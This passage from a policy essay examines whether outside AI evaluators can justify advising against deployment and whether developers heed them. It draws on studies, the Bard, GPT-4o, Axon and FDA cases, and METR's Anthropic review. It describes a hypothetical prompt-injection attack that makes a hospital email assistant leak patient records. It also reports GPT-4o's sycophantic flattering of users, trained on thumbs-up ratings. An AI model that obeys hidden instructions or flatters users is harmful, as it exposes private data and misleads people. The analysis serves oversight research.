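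METR's separate assessment in October estimated that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

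The range includes the threshold of 2, so the measurement alone can't show whether Anthropic has reached it. Anthropic has reached it if the threshold applies unless the evidence rules out a doubling, but not if the evidence must clearly show one. Someone has to choose between those rules, preferably before seeing the result. Better measurements would narrow the range, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities involved are becoming harder to measure.

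### Findings that justify a refusal

Supporters of letting evaluators advise against deployment can accept these limits and still argue that a refusal needs less evidence than an approval. As CSET pointed out after a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, one successful attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but failed attacks can't rule one out, however many there are.

Suppose testers find that messages with hidden instructions can make a hospital's email assistant send out patients' records, and that nobody knows a reliable fix. A rough upper limit on the assistant's benefits is enough for them to advise the hospital not to give it access to those records. If a failure costs $5,000 and happens in 1% of uses, the assistant would have to provide more than $50 of benefit per use to be worthwhile. Testers could reasonably doubt that it saves time worth that much.

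However, a failure that nobody can fix is not enough by itself to justify refusing deployment. Doctors use chemotherapy even though it damages healthy cells, because untreated cancer is often worse. The email assistant might also be safe enough if the hospital used it only to draft replies and gave it no access to records. The testers' finding would then be a reason to refuse one use of the model, but not every use.

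A legal limit makes the evaluator's task easier because legislators have already weighed the benefits and harms. If an evaluator finds that a company in the EU is using AI to infer its employees' emotions for a purpose the AI Act forbids, the company has to stop, however accurate the system is. A measurable limit in a company's own safety framework can also rule out deployment without requiring the evaluator to weigh benefits and harms.

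Evaluators can sometimes also show that no practical test would support a developer's claim. Suppose a model is one of two candidates, one of which causes harm twice as often as the other. Kaur calculates that if the more dangerous candidate causes harm in fewer than about 1.4 of every 100,000 trials, even 100,000 trials without harm would not halve the odds that the model is that candidate. An evaluator could tell the developer this before testing began. Whether it justified refusing deployment would depend on whether the developer had to prove safety or someone else had to prove danger.

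Test results can therefore support advice against deployment, and the reporting-only view goes too far if it rules this out. They support such advice best when the failure is severe enough to outweigh any plausible benefit, or when someone with authority has already set a clear limit. Recommending deployment takes more than test results, because the evaluator also has to rely on an estimate of the benefits and assume there are no serious problems that nobody tested for.

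### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could compare evaluators' judgements before launch with what happened afterwards. Developers would need to publish how often people used each system as well as how often it caused harm, because 40 serious failures in 10,000 uses is a far higher rate than 40 in 100 million. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a review in which the nonprofit Partnership on AI examined how 13 developers document topics such as use, incidents and effects on society.

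Kaur also wants developers to register their decision criteria before testing. Researchers could then see whether a release met those criteria or whether the company had changed them. Researchers could also give several evaluators the same test results, but tell only half of them about the system's benefits, users and alternatives. If both groups gave similar advice, the test results would probably contain most of what evaluators needed. If their advice differed widely, evaluators who see only test results should be much more cautious about recommending for or against deployment.

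The comparison with later events could not test a warning that stopped a launch, because nobody would find out whether the system would have caused the predicted harm. Researchers would learn mostly from warnings that companies ignored, which may differ from the ones they followed. Small, supervised trials like Utah's prescribing pilot could provide some of the missing evidence when the possible harms are limited and easy to reverse.

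## Whether advice against deployment changes decisions

Even well-founded advice is useless unless it changes a decision. If companies reliably fix the faults that testers find, evaluators can just report faults. If companies neglect those reports but listen to explicit advice not to deploy, evaluators should be free to give it. If companies ignore that advice too, the case for a regulator with a veto is stronger.

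### What companies did about 179 findings

Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that AI companies act on what outsiders find. They published the results in November 2026 in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

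The researchers kept only the findings that were adverse, rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to something that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Most of the original findings were not warnings or could not be traced to a particular company, which left 211. Of these, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand.

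For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have publicly documented the response and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the findings (86.0%). Policymakers had visibly taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

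The 86% figure may include findings that companies acted on. A company would count as not having responded if it repaired a fault without announcing it, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator. Companies may do either because they don't want to advertise a weakness or because several testers reported the same one. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%, but nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer.

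Other limits of the study could make companies look better than they are. A company might credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned. The study also covers only published reports, and some contracts let a developer block publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that under such an exit clause, the public may learn only that a review took place.

A finding is also different from a recommendation against release. A tester who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison has found a fault, but might be content for the company to fix it while the chatbot stays on sale. So the study can't show how often companies reject advice not to deploy, but it does show that outsiders usually can't tell whether a finding changed anything. This is a problem for the reporting-only view when the people reading the reports also sell the product.

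The only evidence of what happens when someone advises against a launch comes from individual cases. In the best-known ones, the advisers were the company's own staff or a panel it had appointed.

### Google's reviewers and Bard

In December 2022, a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and became more willing to take risks with AI products. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at the company, told its responsible innovation group that it might have to compromise to speed up the launch of Bard, Google's rival chatbot. Canadian HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot* summarises this account from a Bloomberg investigation, which relied partly on unnamed sources.

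The following February, an employee posted an internal message that read, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw it, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. Staff had found that Bard's advice on scuba diving and landing a plane could get people killed.

In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation saying that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Assessing such risks was their job, so their advice had more formal standing than a message from a worried colleague. Bloomberg reported that Gennai overruled the evaluation. She replied that the decision was not hers alone and that senior leaders from other groups had made it, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”*.

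Shortly afterwards, Google released Bard to the public as a preview, with a notice that it might give inaccurate information. The company's leaders had reasoned that the public might forgive the product's flaws if it was called an experiment. Google kept the chatbot running and renamed it Gemini in 2024.

The reviewers may have influenced the warning label or the limited launch, but the public accounts don't establish this. The accounts do suggest that the reviewers were in a weak position from the start. According to 9to5Google, Bloomberg reported that Google had told staff working on AI ethics not to get in the way of its generative AI tools or try to kill them. Google responded that it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles.

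### Doubts about a ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI's testers were much less definite about an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of how it came to release the update.

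Before a launch, experienced staff at OpenAI talk to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the updated model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and none seems to have formally recommended against launching. OpenAI's other tests had mostly gone well. In an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users, people seemed to like the new version.

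OpenAI relied on favourable numbers over a few experts' impressions. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's A/B tests were a poor check on this fault. During training, the company had begun rewarding the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests also measured ratings and which answers users preferred, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in them. The experts' views deserved weight because they were not based on the same measures.

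OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its procedure. It committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. The new rule gives testers' doubts more weight than they had in April, but OpenAI still decides whether a doubt is serious enough to block a launch.

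This case is better evidence of how a company learns than of whether it follows advice. OpenAI reversed the launch because of users' reactions, and concluded only afterwards that it should have paid more attention to its testers.

### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, received much clearer advice. Its AI Ethics Board had 12 members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. The board could only advise, but Axon had promised to consult it.

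Axon's ethics board spent more than a year on a proposal for a drone that could fire a Taser, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small trial in which police could use the drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The majority agreed that this could save lives and that Axon was willing to adopt meaningful safeguards, but better engineering would have answered few of their objections. Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* explains that the majority thought some police agencies failed to enforce their own rules or punish officers who broke them. They also worried that officers would use force more often and would misuse the drones, as some had misused Tasers on children and on people in restraints.

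The board thought Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also set out the controls a responsible trial would need. For example, it said the drone should never fire autonomously and a police agency should need legislators' permission to use it.

On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, backed by AI surveillance. The board had never considered this use, and members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Nine of the 12 members resigned, explaining in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that Axon had bypassed its own commitment to consult them. One of the nine, Miles Brundage, later led the proposal for AI audits.

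Axon then paused the project. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said he had meant to start a conversation and now had a deeper appreciation of the issues, according to Fronteras' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The board's vote a few weeks earlier had not stopped him. The resignations probably had more effect because they were public, although the announcement had also alarmed people unconnected with the board.

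Axon remained interested in drones after the pause. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* reported that Smith announced partnerships with drone companies and demonstrated new drone technology at a company conference the following year. Axon also bought a military drone maker in 2023.

Another company, the startup Campus Guardian Angel, has since pursued a similar idea. Blad (2026) reported in May that eight schools in Florida and Georgia planned to test its remotely piloted drones, which fire pepper balls and can ram an attacker. One high school with 1,700 students was to have 39. Axon's advisers could influence only Axon, whereas a legislature could have set rules for every supplier.

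Axon had followed the board's advice on other subjects. It withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, and in 2019 it agreed not to put facial recognition in its products. But in December 2025 it began testing body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, that could recognise about 7,000 people on a police watch list, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025). Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, objected that there had been too little public debate and outside vetting. According to the Daily Herald, Smith said the trial was early research and not a product launch. The board's advice had therefore kept facial recognition out of Axon's products for six years, but Axon could reopen the question at any time.

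### OpenAI's advisers on adult content

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of outside researchers and clinicians to advise it on users' well-being. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The same month, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" that could produce erotica.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026 and that the members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get around the age checks. One member, thinking of people who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach".

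OpenAI kept working on the feature. At one point, its age-checking system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. About 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate across all of them would have let in about 12 million. The error rate supported the council's second objection but was irrelevant to the first, since even a perfect age check would not stop adults from becoming dependent.

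In March 2026, OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely. How much the council contributed is unclear. Employees and investors had also objected, and OpenAI said it wanted to wait for long-term research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The company was also cutting back elsewhere, and had shut down its video app, Sora, two days before the news broke, as The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) noted. The council may have slowly persuaded OpenAI, supplied arguments to people with more power, or been right about a feature OpenAI would have dropped anyway.

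### How often the US drug regulator follows its advisers

Drug regulation offers counts of how often advice changes decisions, which anecdotes can't provide. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve a drug, it can ask a committee of outside experts to vote, usually after a public meeting. The vote doesn't bind the agency.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined the minutes of 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. At 219 of them, a committee voted on whether to approve a new drug. The committees voted in favour 149 times and against 66 times, and tied four times. The researchers then checked what the FDA had done a year after each vote, and again in November 2022:

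| | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Committee against, FDA had not approved | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The totals in the second column are smaller because the researchers left out eight votes that a later vote had superseded.

After a year, the FDA had approved only eight of the 66 drugs that its advisers opposed. By November 2022 it had approved a third of those that never got a second vote. Among drugs that eventually reached the market, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. In many cases, an unfavourable vote delayed approval rather than preventing it. New evidence may have appeared during the delay, so a late approval doesn't necessarily mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. But the agency seldom asked the committee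 to review new evidence.

The length of the follow-up also explains an apparent conflict between studies. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) covered 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 and looked only one year ahead. It found that the FDA departed from its committees' advice 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases the agency was stricter than its advisers, according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*. Daval and colleagues' figures are similar at one year, when the FDA was stricter in 22 of 30 disagreements over new drugs. By November 2022, however, the FDA was more lenient in 20 of 25 disagreements.

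The FDA's frequent agreement with its advisory committees doesn't prove that their votes changed its decisions. The committee and the agency look at the same trials, and a drug with poor results would probably be rejected without a vote. Daval and colleagues accept that the advisers may persuade the FDA or just predict its decisions. They also say the FDA may set up committees in ways that favour the answer it wants.

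Overruling a public vote can draw strong criticism, however. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it. According to Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*, the decision caused outrage partly because such disagreements were rare. A study covering six years found only six approvals after a negative vote.

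An agency can avoid inconvenient advice by not asking for it. The FDA held 14 advisory committee meetings in 2025, down from 38 in 2024, according to National Center for Health Research's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said he would rather ask committees general questions, such as how to measure whether drugs for a disease work, than have them vote on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reported that the FDA also went against its advisers more often that year. An AI company could likewise stop consulting an evaluator who kept advising against deployment, unless a law or contract required it to ask.

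### Why some advice has more effect

At Google, OpenAI and Axon, people raised doubts or objections before launch, and all three companies initially continued with their plans, so timing doesn't explain much about these cases. Early advice does leave the option of stopping, which matters most when a launch is hard to undo. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within about a day, whereas FedRAMP's reviewers hesitated to reject a Microsoft product that agencies had used for years.

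Publicity looks more important. Axon and OpenAI each abandoned or paused a project before launch after their advisers' opposition became public, through resignations at Axon and a newspaper report about OpenAI. Google's reviewers objected in private, and Bard was already available when Bloomberg revealed their warning. Google kept it available. Publicity may therefore work best before a launch, when a company has less to lose by changing course. If so, the embedded evaluators' contracts are a concern, because they can delay publication until after a release. But two cases are weak evidence, especially since other people were also objecting in both.

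None of the cases shows whether a duty to accept advice or explain its rejection would work, because no company is known to have been under one. Axon had promised only to consult its board, and it broke that promise without any penalty beyond bad publicity. US law requires the FDA to document the reasons for its decision after a committee makes a recommendation. This requirement could contribute to the high rate of agreement, but nobody can separate its effect from the effects of open meetings or the agency's other rules.

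The FDA also differs from the companies in that it earns nothing from sales of the products it reviews, although drug companies' fees pay for much of its review work. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, so the agency can follow a negative vote by doing nothing. Google's reviewers were asking leaders to stop a launch that was already under way, when those leaders feared losing to a competitor.

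These comparisons probably make companies look less receptive than they are. Reporters are more likely to hear about advisers a company ignored than about a manager who read a warning and quietly cancelled a project. Axon's departing board members listed several decisions they had influenced, most of which attracted far less attention than the drone. Still, in the cases where companies had the strongest commercial reasons to continue, private advice did not stop them.

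### A record that would settle the question

To find out whether advice changes decisions, researchers would need a list of every deployment that an evaluator had advised on, including those it supported. Each entry would give the date and wording of the advice, the evidence behind it, the company's decision, who made it and why, and what happened afterwards. Researchers could then compare decisions after favourable and unfavourable advice, as Daval and colleagues did for drugs.

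Anyone measuring the effect of this advice would still have to distinguish the decisions it changed from those it merely agreed with. One way would be for decision-makers to write down a provisional decision before reading the advice. Suppose evaluators oppose 20 launches and the companies cancel 15 of them, which looks like a 75% success rate. If the companies had already planned to cancel 12 of those 15, the advice changed at most three of the eight decisions it could have changed. Companies might write down provisional decisions that made them look independent or cautious, so someone outside the company would have to collect them at the time.

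*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a way to collect some of this information. After an evaluation, a company would document how it responded to the findings and why, and send this to the evaluator and an oversight body. The evaluator would then retest the system to check that the repairs worked and hadn't caused related problems. The oversight body would receive the full findings, including confidential ones, while patterns across many evaluations could be shared anonymously. Such a record would include the quiet repairs that Casper and colleagues couldn't count. To show whether advice against deployment changes decisions, it would also need to include each recommendation not to deploy and the company's reply.

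Publication would let outsiders check the oversight body's work, and companies don't always insist on controlling what is published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. But METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so even that report is incomplete.

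An experiment could test more directly whether evaluators should go beyond listing faults. Researchers could give officials who buy AI systems the same test results and add a recommendation against deployment to half of the reports. If both groups rejected the system equally often, the recommendation would have added little. Public agencies and hospitals would be better subjects than the leading AI companies, because those companies release too few models for a clear result and their leaders have more money at stake.

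## Whether evaluators chosen by the developer can say no

Giving evaluators the right to advise against a deployment achieves little if they can't risk using it. Developers choose most of their outside evaluators and control what those evaluators see. If this makes evaluators reluctant to say no, someone else should choose them, or a regulator should decide whether the system is deployed. The case for either change is weaker if evaluators object anyway.

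### What an evaluator stands to lose

The most obvious worry is money, because an evaluator paid by a developer may fear that a harsh verdict will send the next contract to someone else. Evaluators disagree about whether to accept such fees. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, because Apollo Research wants evaluation to grow into an established industry. If nobody paid evaluators, only organisations that appealed to donors could do the work.

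Free access to models makes evaluators dependent on developers in a less visible way. METR uses its free access to developers' models for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a quarrel with one developer could slow unrelated work.

Only the developer can give an evaluator access to an unreleased model, so lost access is hard to replace. Suppose an evaluator expects a 90% chance of being invited back after a favourable review and a 60% chance after an unfavourable one. If an invitation leads to ten further projects, the evaluator can expect three fewer projects on average after an unfavourable review, (0.9 − 0.6) × 10, even if it never charges a fee.

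A developer can also influence who does the evaluation. For example, OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends. It could reject a known critic, or Transluce might avoid an argument by not proposing one. Either way, the person most likely to write a harsh verdict would never see the evidence, so the verdict could be milder without anyone softening it.

A company's control over publication can change a report before the company edits it. An evaluator who expects the company to remove supporting evidence may drop a claim that would look weak without it, or soften the claim to get it through review.

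Evaluators and developers belong to the same small professional community. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Experience like hers helps an evaluator know where to look, but people who have friends at a company, or hope to work there, may find it harder to recommend that the company cancel a product.

Refusing payment removes only the first of these pressures. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*, so it can probably manage without developers' money. But it can't buy access to an unreleased model.

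### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that tested another arrangement, and published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

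The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool.
- Other technicians revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. Independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more honestly under the new system, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their character.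 Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution.

A plant could pressure whoever it hired without tying the fee to the result, because it could hire someone else the following year. Random assignment removed that threat. In the earlier example, the evaluator would have the same chance of being invited back after either verdict, so it would lose nothing by saying no.

This result probably applies to AI evaluators too, though the effect may differ in size. Many Gujarat auditors were filing false numbers, whereas an AI evaluator under pressure is more likely to soften its wording or omit a doubtful finding than to falsify results. Organisations such as METR also have a public reputation to protect.

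Checking an AI evaluator's work would also be harder. A second technician can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but a second AI evaluator who reran a benchmark might still reasonably disagree with the first about whether a risk is low. The law also required Gujarat's plants to submit to audits, whereas AI developers mostly admit evaluators voluntarily and could refuse one they had not chosen.

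The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. A common fund for AI evaluators that still let developers choose among them would copy only part of the design. The FRONTIER Act would also leave each company to hire its own verifier.

### A small field with few funders

Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified evaluators, and the 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* suggests that the pool is small. It examined 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe their model testing, and traced each evaluation to the organisation that ran it and its funders. Developers had done 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166, or little more than two per system card.

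The same outside organisations appeared repeatedly in different developers' system cards, and some received money from the developers whose models they helped evaluate. Much of the funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

An evaluator that falls out with a developer has few other funders to turn to. Those funders may agree on which dangers deserve attention, so several evaluators could neglect the same problem. Philanthropic money may also be indirectly linked to developers. METR's donors include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. That link is remote, and METR says it discloses conflicts it cannot remove, but a ban on donations from developers' employees doesn't exclude everyone who might gain from a developer's success.

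The study doesn't show that any of this changed a verdict, because it mapped who did the evaluations and who funded them, not how harsh the evaluations were. It also relies on what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers write the system cards, so an outside review that a developer preferred not to cite would be missing.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. By that standard, assigning evaluators at random from today's pool would often select ones without the right expertise. Goodfire can study a model's internal workings, but that doesn't qualify it to assess biological weapons risks. A body that assigned evaluators would have to select separately from the specialists in each subject, and some subjects might have only one or two.

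### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is a useful test of whether an unpaid evaluator can contradict the developer it depends on for access. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic paid METR no fee but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

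METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure.

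*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave the public a slightly more reassuring impression than it gave in a private version of its report, which METR read. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

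The wording mattered because a doubling is one of the two conditions for Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR used its access to publish a doubt that Anthropic had left out, and Anthropic allowed this despite its redaction rights. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the main finding the same day. METR's disclosure is good evidence that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome conclusion about a company it depends on.

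Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching its conclusion. If METR had instead recommended withholding a model, Anthropic could have replied that METR had misread the data, and METR could not have answered in full. Other experts would have had to decide which organisation to believe without seeing the disputed evidence. A right to publish conclusions is therefore less useful to an evaluator that says no than to one that agrees with the company, since the company has no reason to dispute a favourable conclusion.

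METR had published more freely when it had access to less information. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR said that redacted information had not been important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

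METR does not seem to have lost future access by criticizing developers. In March 2026 it described several new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and in May it critically reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic still gave METR employee-like access that autumn. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, less than a month after METR published weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

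But METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, and none of these publications asked a company to cancel a launch. Companies can tolerate criticism that helps them fix a product, and may even want it. How they would react to advice that would cost them months of sales is still unknown.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff

Evaluators also depend on the company's employees, who can tell them what to look for. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety team. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager, and Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the breach independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

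OpenAI and the three safety team members it fired disagree about why they were fired. Forlini (2026) reported each person's account in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but would not put that in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

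OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. It told reporters that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or give details of the violations. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three researchers denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press.

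Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements who is right. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share things the company had good reason to protect. A company could also use a confidentiality rule to remove an employee who was too helpful to the evaluator. Current employees may know little more than the public does, and an employee who believes Korbak's account has a reason to tell evaluators less, even if the account is wrong.

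The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. The November agreement shows that OpenAI did not end its work with METR, but its agreement with Apollo Research restricts conversations with employees OpenAI hasn't approved. A written list of subjects that any employee may discuss with an evaluator would help, as would an independent review whenever a company dismisses an evaluator's main contact.

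### Desks, drinks and redactions

Critics of embedded evaluation worry more that evaluators will befriend the developer's staff than that the developer will punish evaluators. Krywko interviewed several of these critics in September 2026 for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo said auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and come to see the people they are auditing almost as friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who also runs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

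Both also objected to redaction rights. Dario Amodei had promised that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards still expected redactions to depend on politics and commerce. METR's November report partly supports both Amodei and Edwards. Anthropic left in the unfavourable findings but removed evidence on the grounds that it might help competitors, which is at least partly a commercial reason.

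Evaluators who follow Chiodo's own advice will find it hard to avoid becoming friends with the developer's staff. He says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Sending evaluators back to their own offices would protect their independence but also cut them off from the people who know the most.

Other professions limit the problem with rules on rotation and later employment. In the United States, the lead partner on a public company's audit must step aside after five years, and senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. The published AI agreements contain little about either kind of rule. METR has about 30 people on its technical staff and might find it hard to rotate the few who understand a particular company.

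The evaluators' main reply is that outsiders would know less without them. If METR had refused Anthropic's terms, nobody outside the company could have compared its public and private reports. This is a good defence of accepting imperfect access for now, but it doesn't answer the critics' point that an evaluator may, without noticing, become less willing to criticise. Some evaluators have asked for stronger protections, which suggests they agree that goodwill is not enough.

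### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people from METR and Transluce, who would benefit from the protections. They set five conditions:

| Condition | What companies should accept | Use to an evaluator who opposes a release |
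|---|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators have full editorial control. Developers do not own them, give them other significant business or make rewards depend on findings | It can put its opposition in the report |
| Different viewpoints | Several expert organisations take part and can say where they disagree | Readers can see that it disagreed with the others |
| Transparency | Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their evidence, with only time-limited redactions for a few reasons | It can warn the board before the launch |
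| Protection from retaliation | Companies do not punish unflattering conclusions, and funding continues | It risks less by saying no |
| Access | Evaluators see what highly privileged employees see, and can talk to staff one-on-one | It can collect stronger evidence |

None of the five conditions mentions a recommendation against release. Full editorial control would presumably let an evaluator make that recommendation, and the protection for unflattering conclusions would probably cover it. But a company could meet all five without asking evaluators whether to launch a model, waiting for their answer, or replying to it. An evaluator could also lawfully publish its objection the day after the launch.

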